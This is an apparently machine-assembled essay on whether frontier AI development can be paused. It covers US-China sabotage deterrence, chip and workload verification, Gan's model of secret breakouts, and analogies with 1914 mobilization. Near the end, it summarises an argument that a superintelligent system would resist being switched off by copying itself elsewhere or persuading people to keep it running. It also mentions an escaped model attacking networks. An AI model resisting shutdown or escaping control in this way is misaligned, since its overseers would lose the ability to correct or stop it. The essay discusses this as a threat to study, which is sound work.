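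*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a way to restrain both countries without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that no major power would allow a rival to gain sole control of superintelligence. To prevent this, a government could hack the rival's training run, attack the power stations that supply it or, as a last resort, bomb the data center.

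*Superintelligence Strategy* uses the term "mutual assured AI malfunction" for a standoff in which governments threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. If every government expects sabotage, none should think it worthwhile to rush for superintelligence. To make the standoff safer, the paper proposes that governments explain in advance what would provoke an attack, and that companies build data centers far from cities.

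Critics worry that this could reward striking first. Unlike missiles in submarines, a large data center is hard to hide or protect. A government that thinks its rival is months from a decisive advantage would want to attack before then. The rival, expecting this, might secretly disperse its computers or attack first. In Schelling's game of reciprocal fear, even a small suspicion can lead to war when the gain from striking first is large.

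The worry is greatest if one side can disable the other's program while protecting its own. If both programs remain exposed after the first attack, the attacker should expect to lose its data centers too, and deterrence may hold. But each government would have to judge correctly how close its rival was to the threshold. Copies of a model may also survive the destruction of the computers that trained it, in which case sabotage might only lead the rival to hide its program better.

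### Checking chips, training and research

Both the treaty and Plan A begin with chips, because frontier training needs thousands of them and only a few factories can make them. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory. Governments would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, satellite pictures, informants and surprise inspections. Plan A estimates that this would locate 98.5 percent of chips. The owners would then move them to data centers that both countries could audit.

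Inspectors would also have to know what the chips were doing. In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) writes that inspectors can check that a data center only runs permitted models, for instance by recomputing a sample of its output, or they can allow some training and check that it stays within agreed limits, which is arguably harder. Plan A starts with the first approach and adds the second later. Lui warns against putting nearly all the money and political effort into the first.

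In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested whether an outsider could detect forbidden training from the electric current a chip draws. Kimpson clipped a sensor around the power supply, recorded 23.4 hours of idling, training and ordinary use, and trained a detection program only on permitted work. The program flagged at least 99.9 percent of the intervals that contained training, even when Kimpson tried five ways of disguising it. When training alternated with permitted work, the program detected all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

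The method also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, so inspectors would need some way to combine the readings. The method also fails without warning if the operator secretly trains a model during the first recording, when the program is learning to recognize permitted work. Inspectors would have to supervise that recording closely.

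None of this is ready for use in a treaty. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a pause on training today would probably mean shutting data centers down and watching them with satellites and inspectors. Inspectors can already tell whether a large building is drawing power, so better tools would mostly make a pause cheaper by allowing the data centers to reopen for permitted work. Astral Codex Ten reports that Plan A's monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare.

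American companies could start on part of this without China. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) suggests that they regularly report how much of their computing goes to research on new capabilities, to safety research and to customers, and let outside auditors check the figures. Lifland argues that nearly every other limit depends on such reports, because a company could otherwise evade the limit by using computers that nobody was monitoring.

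Research is harder to check than training because developing a new idea may take only a few people and a modest number of chips. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews with researchers and on whistleblowers. These methods can expose a large secret project, which needs many people to keep quiet, but they are less likely to catch a small team.

### Leaving an agreement

If one country announces that it is leaving the pause, the other can restart the same day, so an open exit is less dangerous than a secret one. A notice period, like the three months in the 1963 test-ban treaty, helps only if the country leaving has not used the pause to prepare a head start.

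Plan A is meant to remove the head start by making both countries lose their newest computers when the deal ends. China would build its new data centers in Canada, within easy reach of American forces, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, next to China. If the deal collapsed, the Americans and Canadians would move to seize the Chinese data centers, and China would destroy the centers before they could be taken. China could likewise move against the American ones in Mongolia. The planners call this "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction".

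The arrangement has the same weakness as deterrence by sabotage. A country that captured its rival's data centers intact, or destroyed them while saving its own, would gain a large advantage, so in a crisis each government might want to move first. If nobody destroys the data centers, their computers also make the race faster. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* reports that Thomas Larsen, one of the planners, considers the building program a good idea only if the monitoring works, the mutual destruction works, and faster progress is worth having.

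The coalition proposed by Scher and colleagues would use export controls and sanctions and, if necessary, disrupt any project to build superintelligence. A country that left would presumably face the same treatment as one that never joined. This makes leaving unattractive for a small country, but it would do much less to keep the United States or China in, because the coalition depends on both to enforce its rules.

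### The clock in Gan's model

Even a pause that both countries observe may become harder to sustain with time. The economist Li Gan shows why with a mathematical model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). In Gan's scenario, a leader and a follower six months behind agree to pause for 36 months. Both stop improving their AI models but continue safety research.

The main danger is a secret breakout, in which one country resumes work on stronger models while the other still waits. If the follower breaks out, its catch-up time is the number of months it needs to reach the level at which the leader stopped. The leader's response window starts when the breakout begins, so it includes the time the leader needs to discover the breakout. In the main example, the leader can restart immediately, so its response window equals the follower's catch-up time.

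Gan measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI automates machine learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader's capability, *F*, grows at this speed:

d*F*/d*t* = φ(*F*) × (*xK*)^½

*K* is the leader's total computing power, and *x* is the share it spends on making models more capable. φ(*F*) measures how productive research is with models of capability *F*. It rises tenfold over the scale because better models help with research. The power of ½ means a country needs four times the computing power to go twice as fast. In the example, computing power doubles every six months, so a country's research capacity doubles every year.

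The follower's capability, *B*, grows in two ways:

d*B*/d*t* = *a* × 2^(*t*/12) × φ(*B*)/φ(0) + δ × (*F* − *B*)

The first term is the follower's own research, which starts at a speed set by *a* and doubles every 12 months, not counting any gains from better models. The second is diffusion, which is everything the follower learns or copies from the leader. Each month, diffusion closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining gap, about 10.6 percent in the example. Diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at first, but less as the gap narrows. This is why a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

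A simpler version of the model assumes that the follower's own research proceeds at constant speed. The follower then catches up in time ln(1 + *u*)/δ, where *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader halts. If *u* is 3.9, catching up takes twice as long as the original lag.

The time the follower needs to catch up shrinks during a pause because its supply of chips keeps growing. Suppose the follower complies for two years and then starts a secret breakout. The capability gap is the same as on the first day, but the follower has 16 times the computing power and can do its own research four times as fast. Its catch-up time falls by only about half because extra computing power does not speed up diffusion.

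Monitoring has to catch cheating within this shrinking window. The table gives the monitoring Gan's example needs, in expected discoveries per month of cheating:

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

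An open race is worth 1.0 to each country, so by month 24 both would rather race than pay for the monitoring.

### What monitoring is worth

Gan derives these values from a game. A joint pause is worth 2.5 to each country before it pays for monitoring, and a successful secret breakout is worth 3.2. A country that pauses while its rival breaks out gets 0.6. Without monitoring, each country would break out, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

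The numbers come from simple assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to a country, and sole control of advanced AI is worth another 4. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both countries pause, 20 percent if only one pauses and 40 percent if neither does. Pausing lowers a country's payoff by 0.2, and developing lowers it by 0.8. In a joint pause the countries share control equally, so each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5.

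If the leader discovers a breakout in time, it restarts its program, and both countries end up in the race worth 1.0. A country that cheats can expect 3.2 − 2.2*q*, where *q* is the chance that inspectors discover the breakout within the response window. Keeping the agreement is worth 2.5, so cheating is the worse choice if *q* is above about 32 percent.

In Gan's model, each country gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, so it will spend no more than that on monitoring. At the price Gan assumes, spending 1.5 gives a 32 percent chance of discovering cheating within 6.89 months. The response window shrinks to 6.89 months at month 18.9. From then on, a voluntary agreement no longer works, because monitoring strong enough to deter cheating costs more than a country gains by pausing.

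Small changes move this date a long way:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

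Matched safety research makes the pause safer, and so more valuable to both sides. Gan assumes it cuts the 10 percent risk of catastrophe by about a third, which reduces the window the inspectors need to 5.44 months. With half-price monitoring, the pause can hold until month 31.8. After that, the scheduled restart would come before a secret breakout could succeed, so the game no longer applies. At twice the price, the inspectors would need 13.8 months, longer than the window on the first day.

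Even when a pause can hold in the model, both countries will race if each expects the other to.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The payoffs, the cost of monitoring and the calibration are all assumptions. Gan says there is no evidence to guide the values assigned to survival and control, and takes the speed of progress and the risk of catastrophe from the AI Futures Project's scenario. Month 18.9 is so an illustration, not a forecast for a real treaty. The more reliable result is that growing computing power makes a secret breakout faster even when neither country has acted.

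Gan also tried the much higher risks in that scenario, where a race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would rather let a cheat win than restart the race, so its threat to restart would not deter anyone at first. After six months of safety research, a race is safer and the threat becomes believable. The pause can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

The deterrence standard is also weak. If a government decided to cheat anyway, it would succeed about 68 percent of the time. Cutting that to 10 percent on the first day of the pause would take six times as much monitoring and cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what either gains from the pause.

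Gan also assumes that a secret program would have all of the follower's computing power, which makes its progress too fast for the plans described above. Plan A would leave a country that cheated with perhaps 1.5 percent of its chips. Under the square-root rule, those chips would give about 12 percent of the usual research speed. If the country could add no more chips, it would need nearly 12 years to make the progress that a full-speed program makes in its first year. This rough calculation agrees with the AI Futures Project's estimate that a hidden project would take more than a decade to become decisive.

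If inspectors missed 10 percent of the chips, the same calculation gives about four and a half years, which is shorter than Plan A's five-year pause. Finding the chips is therefore very important. *Additional research for Plan A* says that the planners had different intuitions about secret projects and remain uncertain.

Plan A also brings China level with the United States before the long pause begins. Gan's model suggests this is risky, because a country that secretly broke the pause would not have to catch up before pulling ahead. If a 12-month lead would be decisive, Gan finds that a pause between equals can hold only until month 12.4, assuming monitoring at the usual price and no limit on the secret program's chips. Good chip tracking would matter even more in a pause between equals.

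The benefits of the pause are uncertain too. In Gan's scenario, a joint 24-month pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80 percent to 7 percent. This assumes that the danger ends when the first country completes its program safely, perhaps because it can then protect everyone. If the other country's program remains dangerous until it too is complete, the chance after the same pause is 79 percent.

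### What the governments have done

Neither government has accepted anything like these plans, and Trump has rejected slowing down. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* quotes Xi Jinping urging China to "take the lead and win advantages" in AI. The paper argues that China treats AI more as a means to economic growth than as a race to build a human-level system. If so, China might give up superintelligence more easily than ordinary uses of AI.

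China has also stated general positions that could support a deal. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for AI to remain under human control and opposes attempts to keep other countries from developing the technology. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. These statements leave open whether China would admit foreign inspectors to its data centers.

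The two governments would also have to settle who ends up ahead. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not sign a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress to get a mutual agreement. Plan A offers China access to American research and time to catch up. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that these are the concessions Washington is most likely to reject, while Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Better monitoring cannot settle this disagreement, because both governments could trust the inspectors completely and still want to be first.

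A large American lead gives China a reason to accept a tie and gives both countries more time to respond to cheating, but it also makes Washington less willing to pause. If the lead disappears, Washington may want a deal more just as it becomes harder to police.

CISS, a security research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and the Brookings Institution in Washington have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security since October 2019. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported in September that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two leaders' next meeting. Analysts interviewed for CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* warned that the AI race could drive humanity "off a cliff".

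A US–China hotline for AI incidents is a much smaller measure than a pause and does not slow training. One government can use it to tell the other that an escaped model, not its own army, is attacking foreign networks. This could prevent a hasty response, as the nuclear hotline did in 1967.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, covers more countries but commits them to little. Six governments, including France and Canada, signed it with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Neither the United States nor China signed. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that the signers promised to warn each other of serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

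## Where the comparison with 1914 holds and where it fails

Nobody has yet tried a long pause in AI development, so people have looked to history for how one might go. Several writers have compared AI with 1914, but few asked whether a program can stop, and they drew conflicting lessons.

### What other writers took from 1914

*The Algorithms of August* (2018), an article from the Washington think tank CNAS, echoes the title of Tuchman's book but mostly explains why AI is unlike battleships or nuclear weapons. AI is general-purpose software, and in 2016 North American companies invested more than ten times as much in it as the US government spent on unclassified AI programs. The article therefore predicts many overlapping races rather than a single contest between the United States and China. Its claim that AI is "software—not hardware" is much less accurate now, because the largest training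 runs depend on huge data centers.

In May 2023 Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, said that the United States and China were in "the classic pre-world war one situation", with little room for either to make concessions. But he thought this was "not a normal circumstance, because of mutually assured destruction and artificial intelligence" (Fortune, 2023). Country Squire Magazine's *A Response to Henry Kissinger Part II* (2023) finds the armies' dependence on trains analogous to the dangers of AI, "though in a basic way".

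The blogger robertsdavidn develops that idea by comparing mobilization to a computer program that the generals wrote but could no longer control once it was running, much as people fear losing control of AI. The comparison relies on the strong form of the timetable thesis, which most historians reject. It better fits Levy's narrower claim that rigid plans leave few options in a crisis.

Lieutenant General Michael Groen drew almost the opposite lesson from 1914 when he ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. According to Breaking Defense, he was worried by the example of the cavalry who charged machine guns with lances. Their commanders had used trains and telephones for years without working out what industrial technology would do to a battlefield. Groen wanted the American military to adopt AI quickly so that it would not make the same mistake.

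In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Is 2026 the New 1914?*, the Yale historian Odd Arne Westad argues that the present resembles the years before 1914 more than it does the Cold War or the 1930s, with globalization in retreat, new powers rising and nationalism growing. He adds that no two situations are alike. His main advice is to end small conflicts before they spread. The host, James Lindsay, writes in the Council's *The Rising Threat of Great Power War and the Lessons of 1914* that doing so may matter even more today, because AI "increasingly puts some decisions beyond human reach".

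### How analogies mislead

People can use 1914 to argue for speed or for caution by choosing different parts of the story. Their version of it may also be outdated. Gavin notes that international relations scholars cite July 1914 as readily as politicians cite the Munich agreement of 1938, and that many still rely on accounts of the crisis that historians have long disputed. Anyone who believes the timetables caused the war will tend to expect AI programs to be unstoppable too, whatever the facts about AI.

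Gavin recommends Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992), a study of how American officials decided to fight in Vietnam in 1965. Khong argues that the officials used analogies to judge what kind of problem they faced, what was at stake and what might work, not merely to sell a decision. They often chose a case for its surface resemblance and kept it after critics pointed out the differences. Many preferred the Korean War, in which the United States had saved the South from an invasion. George Ball, a senior diplomat, warned that Vietnam looked more like the French defeat there in 1954, but he persuaded few of them.

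In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May recommend listing the similarities and differences between two situations before drawing any lesson. They also want officials to separate what they know from what they presume. Gavin recalls that they once compared this to sex education for teenagers, since officials will use historical analogies anyway and may as well use them more safely.

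Choosing 1914 is also a problem because people study the July crisis for its catastrophic end and pay less attention to the crises of the previous decade that ended without a general war. Jervis, in his introduction to the forum he wrote with colleagues, points out that the debate about the war's causes would be very different if the war had ended quickly. Judging from 1914 alone would therefore make stopping look harder than it usually is. The nuclear alerts and the test moratorium help correct this, although they are only a few cases and people remember them partly because they ended well.

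### The cases side by side

| | Armies in 1914 | Nuclear testing, 1958–61 | AI companies in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How fast a stop takes effect** | At once before the telegrams go out, days afterwards | At once, after a last round of tests | 35 seconds by design, over two hours in September |
| **Who can order it** | The monarch, against his generals' advice | Each head of government | The company's leaders |
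| **Was there a plan for stopping?** | No | Only a start date and an offer of one year | Partly, and mostly written after the July incident |
| **What delay costs against a rival** | A day is 5% of Germany's three-week lead | Eight months cost the United States little | A week is 8% of a three-month lead |
| **Can the rival see the stop?** | No | Yes, except for small underground tests | Only with inspectors or outside evaluators |
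| **Does strength keep growing?** | Hardly | Slowly, through design work | Yes, as new chips arrive |
| **Does continuing lead straight to disaster?** | Yes for Germany, within days | No | Nobody knows |

The comparison holds best in planning. The German and Russian staffs had no current plan for the smaller or different moves their rulers wanted, and OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed when the company needed it. But an AI company can fix this more easily, because it can practise stopping and restarting a training run whenever it likes. As robertsdavidn points out, an army could not rehearse a full mobilization, because the rehearsal would have been too large and would have alarmed neighbouring countries.

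AI companies may also get more warnings than governments did in 1914. According to Axios, Sam Altman said the Hugging Face break-in was the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", and that it forced OpenAI to pause its own training. The break-in did limited damage, and OpenAI could change its methods before the next problem. In 1914 the first general mobilizations under the new plans led directly to war.

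Gavin, who wrote about computer warfare rather than AI, thinks visibility is one of the biggest differences between railways and computers. Railways run in the open, so a foreign spy can count the lines and wagons, and nobody can carry out an anonymous attack by train. Software is small, easy to hide and hard to measure before someone uses it. AI is partly visible, since satellite images can reveal a data center but not whether it is training a model or answering customers. In the article published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Amir writes that "you cannot inspect a model the way you inspect a reactor".

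Being able to see the railways did not help Berlin much on the night the Tsar held back, though, because the order he stopped was still in a telegraph office. A rival needs to know what the other side has decided as well as what equipment it owns. Gavin also notes that Europe had few institutions where governments could explain themselves to each other, and that civilians and soldiers in the same government often did not share their plans. Trains had given governments less time to decide without making the decisions easier. AI companies and governments may be in a similar position now, though outside evaluators working inside the companies are a start.

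The last big difference in the table is what happens during a wait. If both armies had waited in 1914, the diplomats could have had more time, but the balance would have stayed about the same and the armies themselves would have been no safer. AI companies keep receiving chips during a pause, which makes a secret restart more dangerous, as Gan shows. But safety research also continues, and in Gan's example a year of it cuts the danger at every later level of capability by almost two thirds.

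### How much of a lead each stop used up

Suppose a company leads its nearest American rival by three months, or 91 days. If the rival carries on and the company makes no progress, a two-week stop uses up 14 of those days, about 15 percent of the lead. The table repeats the calculation for each of the main stops of 2026 and for a six-month lead. The last column applies the same shares to the three-week lead Germany expected to have over Russia in 1914.

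| Stop | Share of a three-month lead | Share of a six-month lead | Equivalent in 1914 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August (14 days) | 15% | 8% | 3.2 or 1.6 days |
| OpenAI, September (11 days) | 12% | 6% | 2.5 or 1.3 days |
| Anthropic, from November (six weeks) | 46% | 23% | 9.7 or 4.8 days |

In 1914 Bethmann held back the German generals for about two days, or 10 percent of the lead, and the deployment still worked. The Tsar's change of mind cost Russia one day. OpenAI's pauses were therefore roughly the same size as delays the armies of 1914 absorbed. Anthropic's was much larger in proportion. With a three-month lead, it was like asking Moltke to wait nearly ten days while Russia kept mobilizing, which he would certainly have refused.

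The percentages probably overstate what the companies lost, because none of them stopped all its work. OpenAI's full September pause may have lasted only about six days, which is 7 percent of a three-month lead. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two or three days, which would lower its figure to about 3 percent. OpenAI and Anthropic also each stopped some work during the same few months, so neither gained the full benefit of the other's pause.

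But a company may not have a three-month lead. If two companies are level, a six-week stop puts one of them up to six weeks behind. A rival with plenty of chips can also close a gap in less time than the leader took to open it. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind catches a halted leader in 4.4 months if the two have equal computing power, and American companies are more evenly matched than the leader and follower in Gan's main example. If the available time is 4.4 months, Anthropic's six weeks would use 31 percent of it instead of 23 percent.

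Losing the same share of time also doesn't always do the same harm. Germany needed its three weeks for a single campaign against France and could not regain them once Russia was ready. An AI company that loses a month may lose some customers and then recover with its next model, so for ordinary commercial competition the calculation makes these stops look more dangerous than they were. It is a better guide if a short lead could one day give a company or country lasting control.

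### Danger from one's own product

In 1914 a general staff knew which armies it might have to fight, and stopping mobilization alone left its country more exposed to them. An AI developer has rivals too, but its own model may be just as dangerous to it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists three dangers of racing: being overtaken, provoking a war, and losing control of one's own creation. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races, but the third is new.

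A frontier AI developer has a selfish reason to stop that Moltke did not have, because an AI built too quickly might turn on its developer. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) argues that going fast is not clearly good even for those who care only about themselves. Germany's generals might have regretted mobilizing if France won, but they did not have to fear that their own army would turn on them because they had assembled it too quickly.

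If one side halts alone, its rival's AI could still escape and harm everyone. When several developers can each cause a disaster, the least cautious one decides the outcome, which Rendall and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse. In Gan's model, when a foreign follower was racing the leader, a monthly limit on risk and a lag in using new AI models for research both made the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe but made a catastrophe more likely overall. Both measures slowed the leader late in the process, when the follower could catch up and operate dangerous systems of its own.

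A halt by one company is therefore most useful against a fault in a particular model, as in OpenAI's pauses, and much less useful against a danger that all developers are approaching. The second case resembles 1914 more than it first seems to, because the company, like the powers then, has to worry about what others will do while it waits.

It is also unclear who is racing. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear, at least in public, to be racing towards superintelligence, and that American talk of a race could push it into one. In 1914 Germany and Russia each treated the other's precautions as evidence of a coming attack. But they had real armies to count, while a government can frighten itself about a foreign AI project on much thinner evidence.

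Germany knew in 1914 the date on which continuing would mean attacking Liège, but an AI company has no such date. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. Spread evenly, 10 percent over ten years is about 1 percent a year, or roughly 0.1 percent for each six-week delay. The risk is unlikely to be spread so evenly, but the arithmetic shows why a company can accept each next step even if it considers the whole course reckless.

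Fear of a rival can make people accept much larger risks. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Rendall and colleagues quote, warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. Moltke made a similar choice when he urged Germany to act quickly even though he expected ruin.

The railway comparison is also too reassuring because a future AI system, unlike a train, could resist being stopped. Rendall and colleagues argue that a superintelligent system would have a strong reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, since being switched off would defeat almost any goal it had. It might copy itself elsewhere or persuade people to leave it running. Being able to switch off today's models in 35 seconds is weak evidence that people could stop such a system.

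### Standing at the frontier

An army that has finished mobilizing can in principle wait at the border, because its soldiers cannot resign and no competitor can recruit them. A paused AI company can lose its best engineers to a company that is still training models, and many of its customers can leave at short notice. Kennedy found during the nuclear test moratorium that scientists would not stay ready indefinitely for experiments that might never happen.

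But waiting was expensive for the armies too. Nearly two thirds of the mobilized German army were reservists. The state had to feed them while farms and factories did without them. Israel faced the same difficulty in 1967.

An AI company can halt its training and keep most of its business, as OpenAI did. Some staff may be more likely to stay if the company slows down, given how many signed the employees' letter.

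For the first few months, a company can therefore probably wait more easily than a mobilized army could. After that, how easily it can wait depends on whether rivals release much better models. A joint pause removes much of this pressure, whereas two opposing armies that both halted would still have had to pay for their idle men.

### No last day

The German concentration of troops had a planned last day, so Moltke could offer to finish it and then send troops east. AI development has no equivalent completion date. An article from the Lowy Institute objects to calling it a race at all, partly because the word suggests a finish line. Without a set end, an executive who promises to stop after the next model can make the same promise again once that model is finished.

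A halt in AI development has no natural end. The Kaiser was waiting for an answer from London that would settle the matter. A company that stops until its models are safe needs to decide beforehand what evidence would be enough, and there is no agreed test yet for whether a much more capable model is safe to build.

The lack of a final day also helps anyone who wants to stop. Each training run ends, and the gap before the next one is a convenient time to pause. Anthropic used such a gap in November. A company that misses one chance will usually get another within months, while the Tsar had only a few hours before the second order went out.

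Some researchers think that if AI can improve itself fast enough, the first country to reach superintelligence might gain an advantage that nobody could reverse. Rendall and colleagues take this possibility seriously but note the view that spies could soon copy whatever the leader had built. Much of the argument about how harmful a delay would be depends on whether a lead would last. Losing a month is a business problem if leads are temporary, but it could matter more than it did to Moltke if the first country to reach superintelligence wins permanently.

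Gan's scenario illustrates how a company could lose more ground by stopping later. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to cross the whole capability scale, covering about 4 percent of it in the first three months and about half in the last three. A company that gave up a three-month lead would therefore lose very little at the beginning but about half the scale near the end. Gan also assumes that three quarters of the danger falls in the second half of the scale, so in this scenario stopping would do the most good near the end, which is also when a company would lose the most ground by it.
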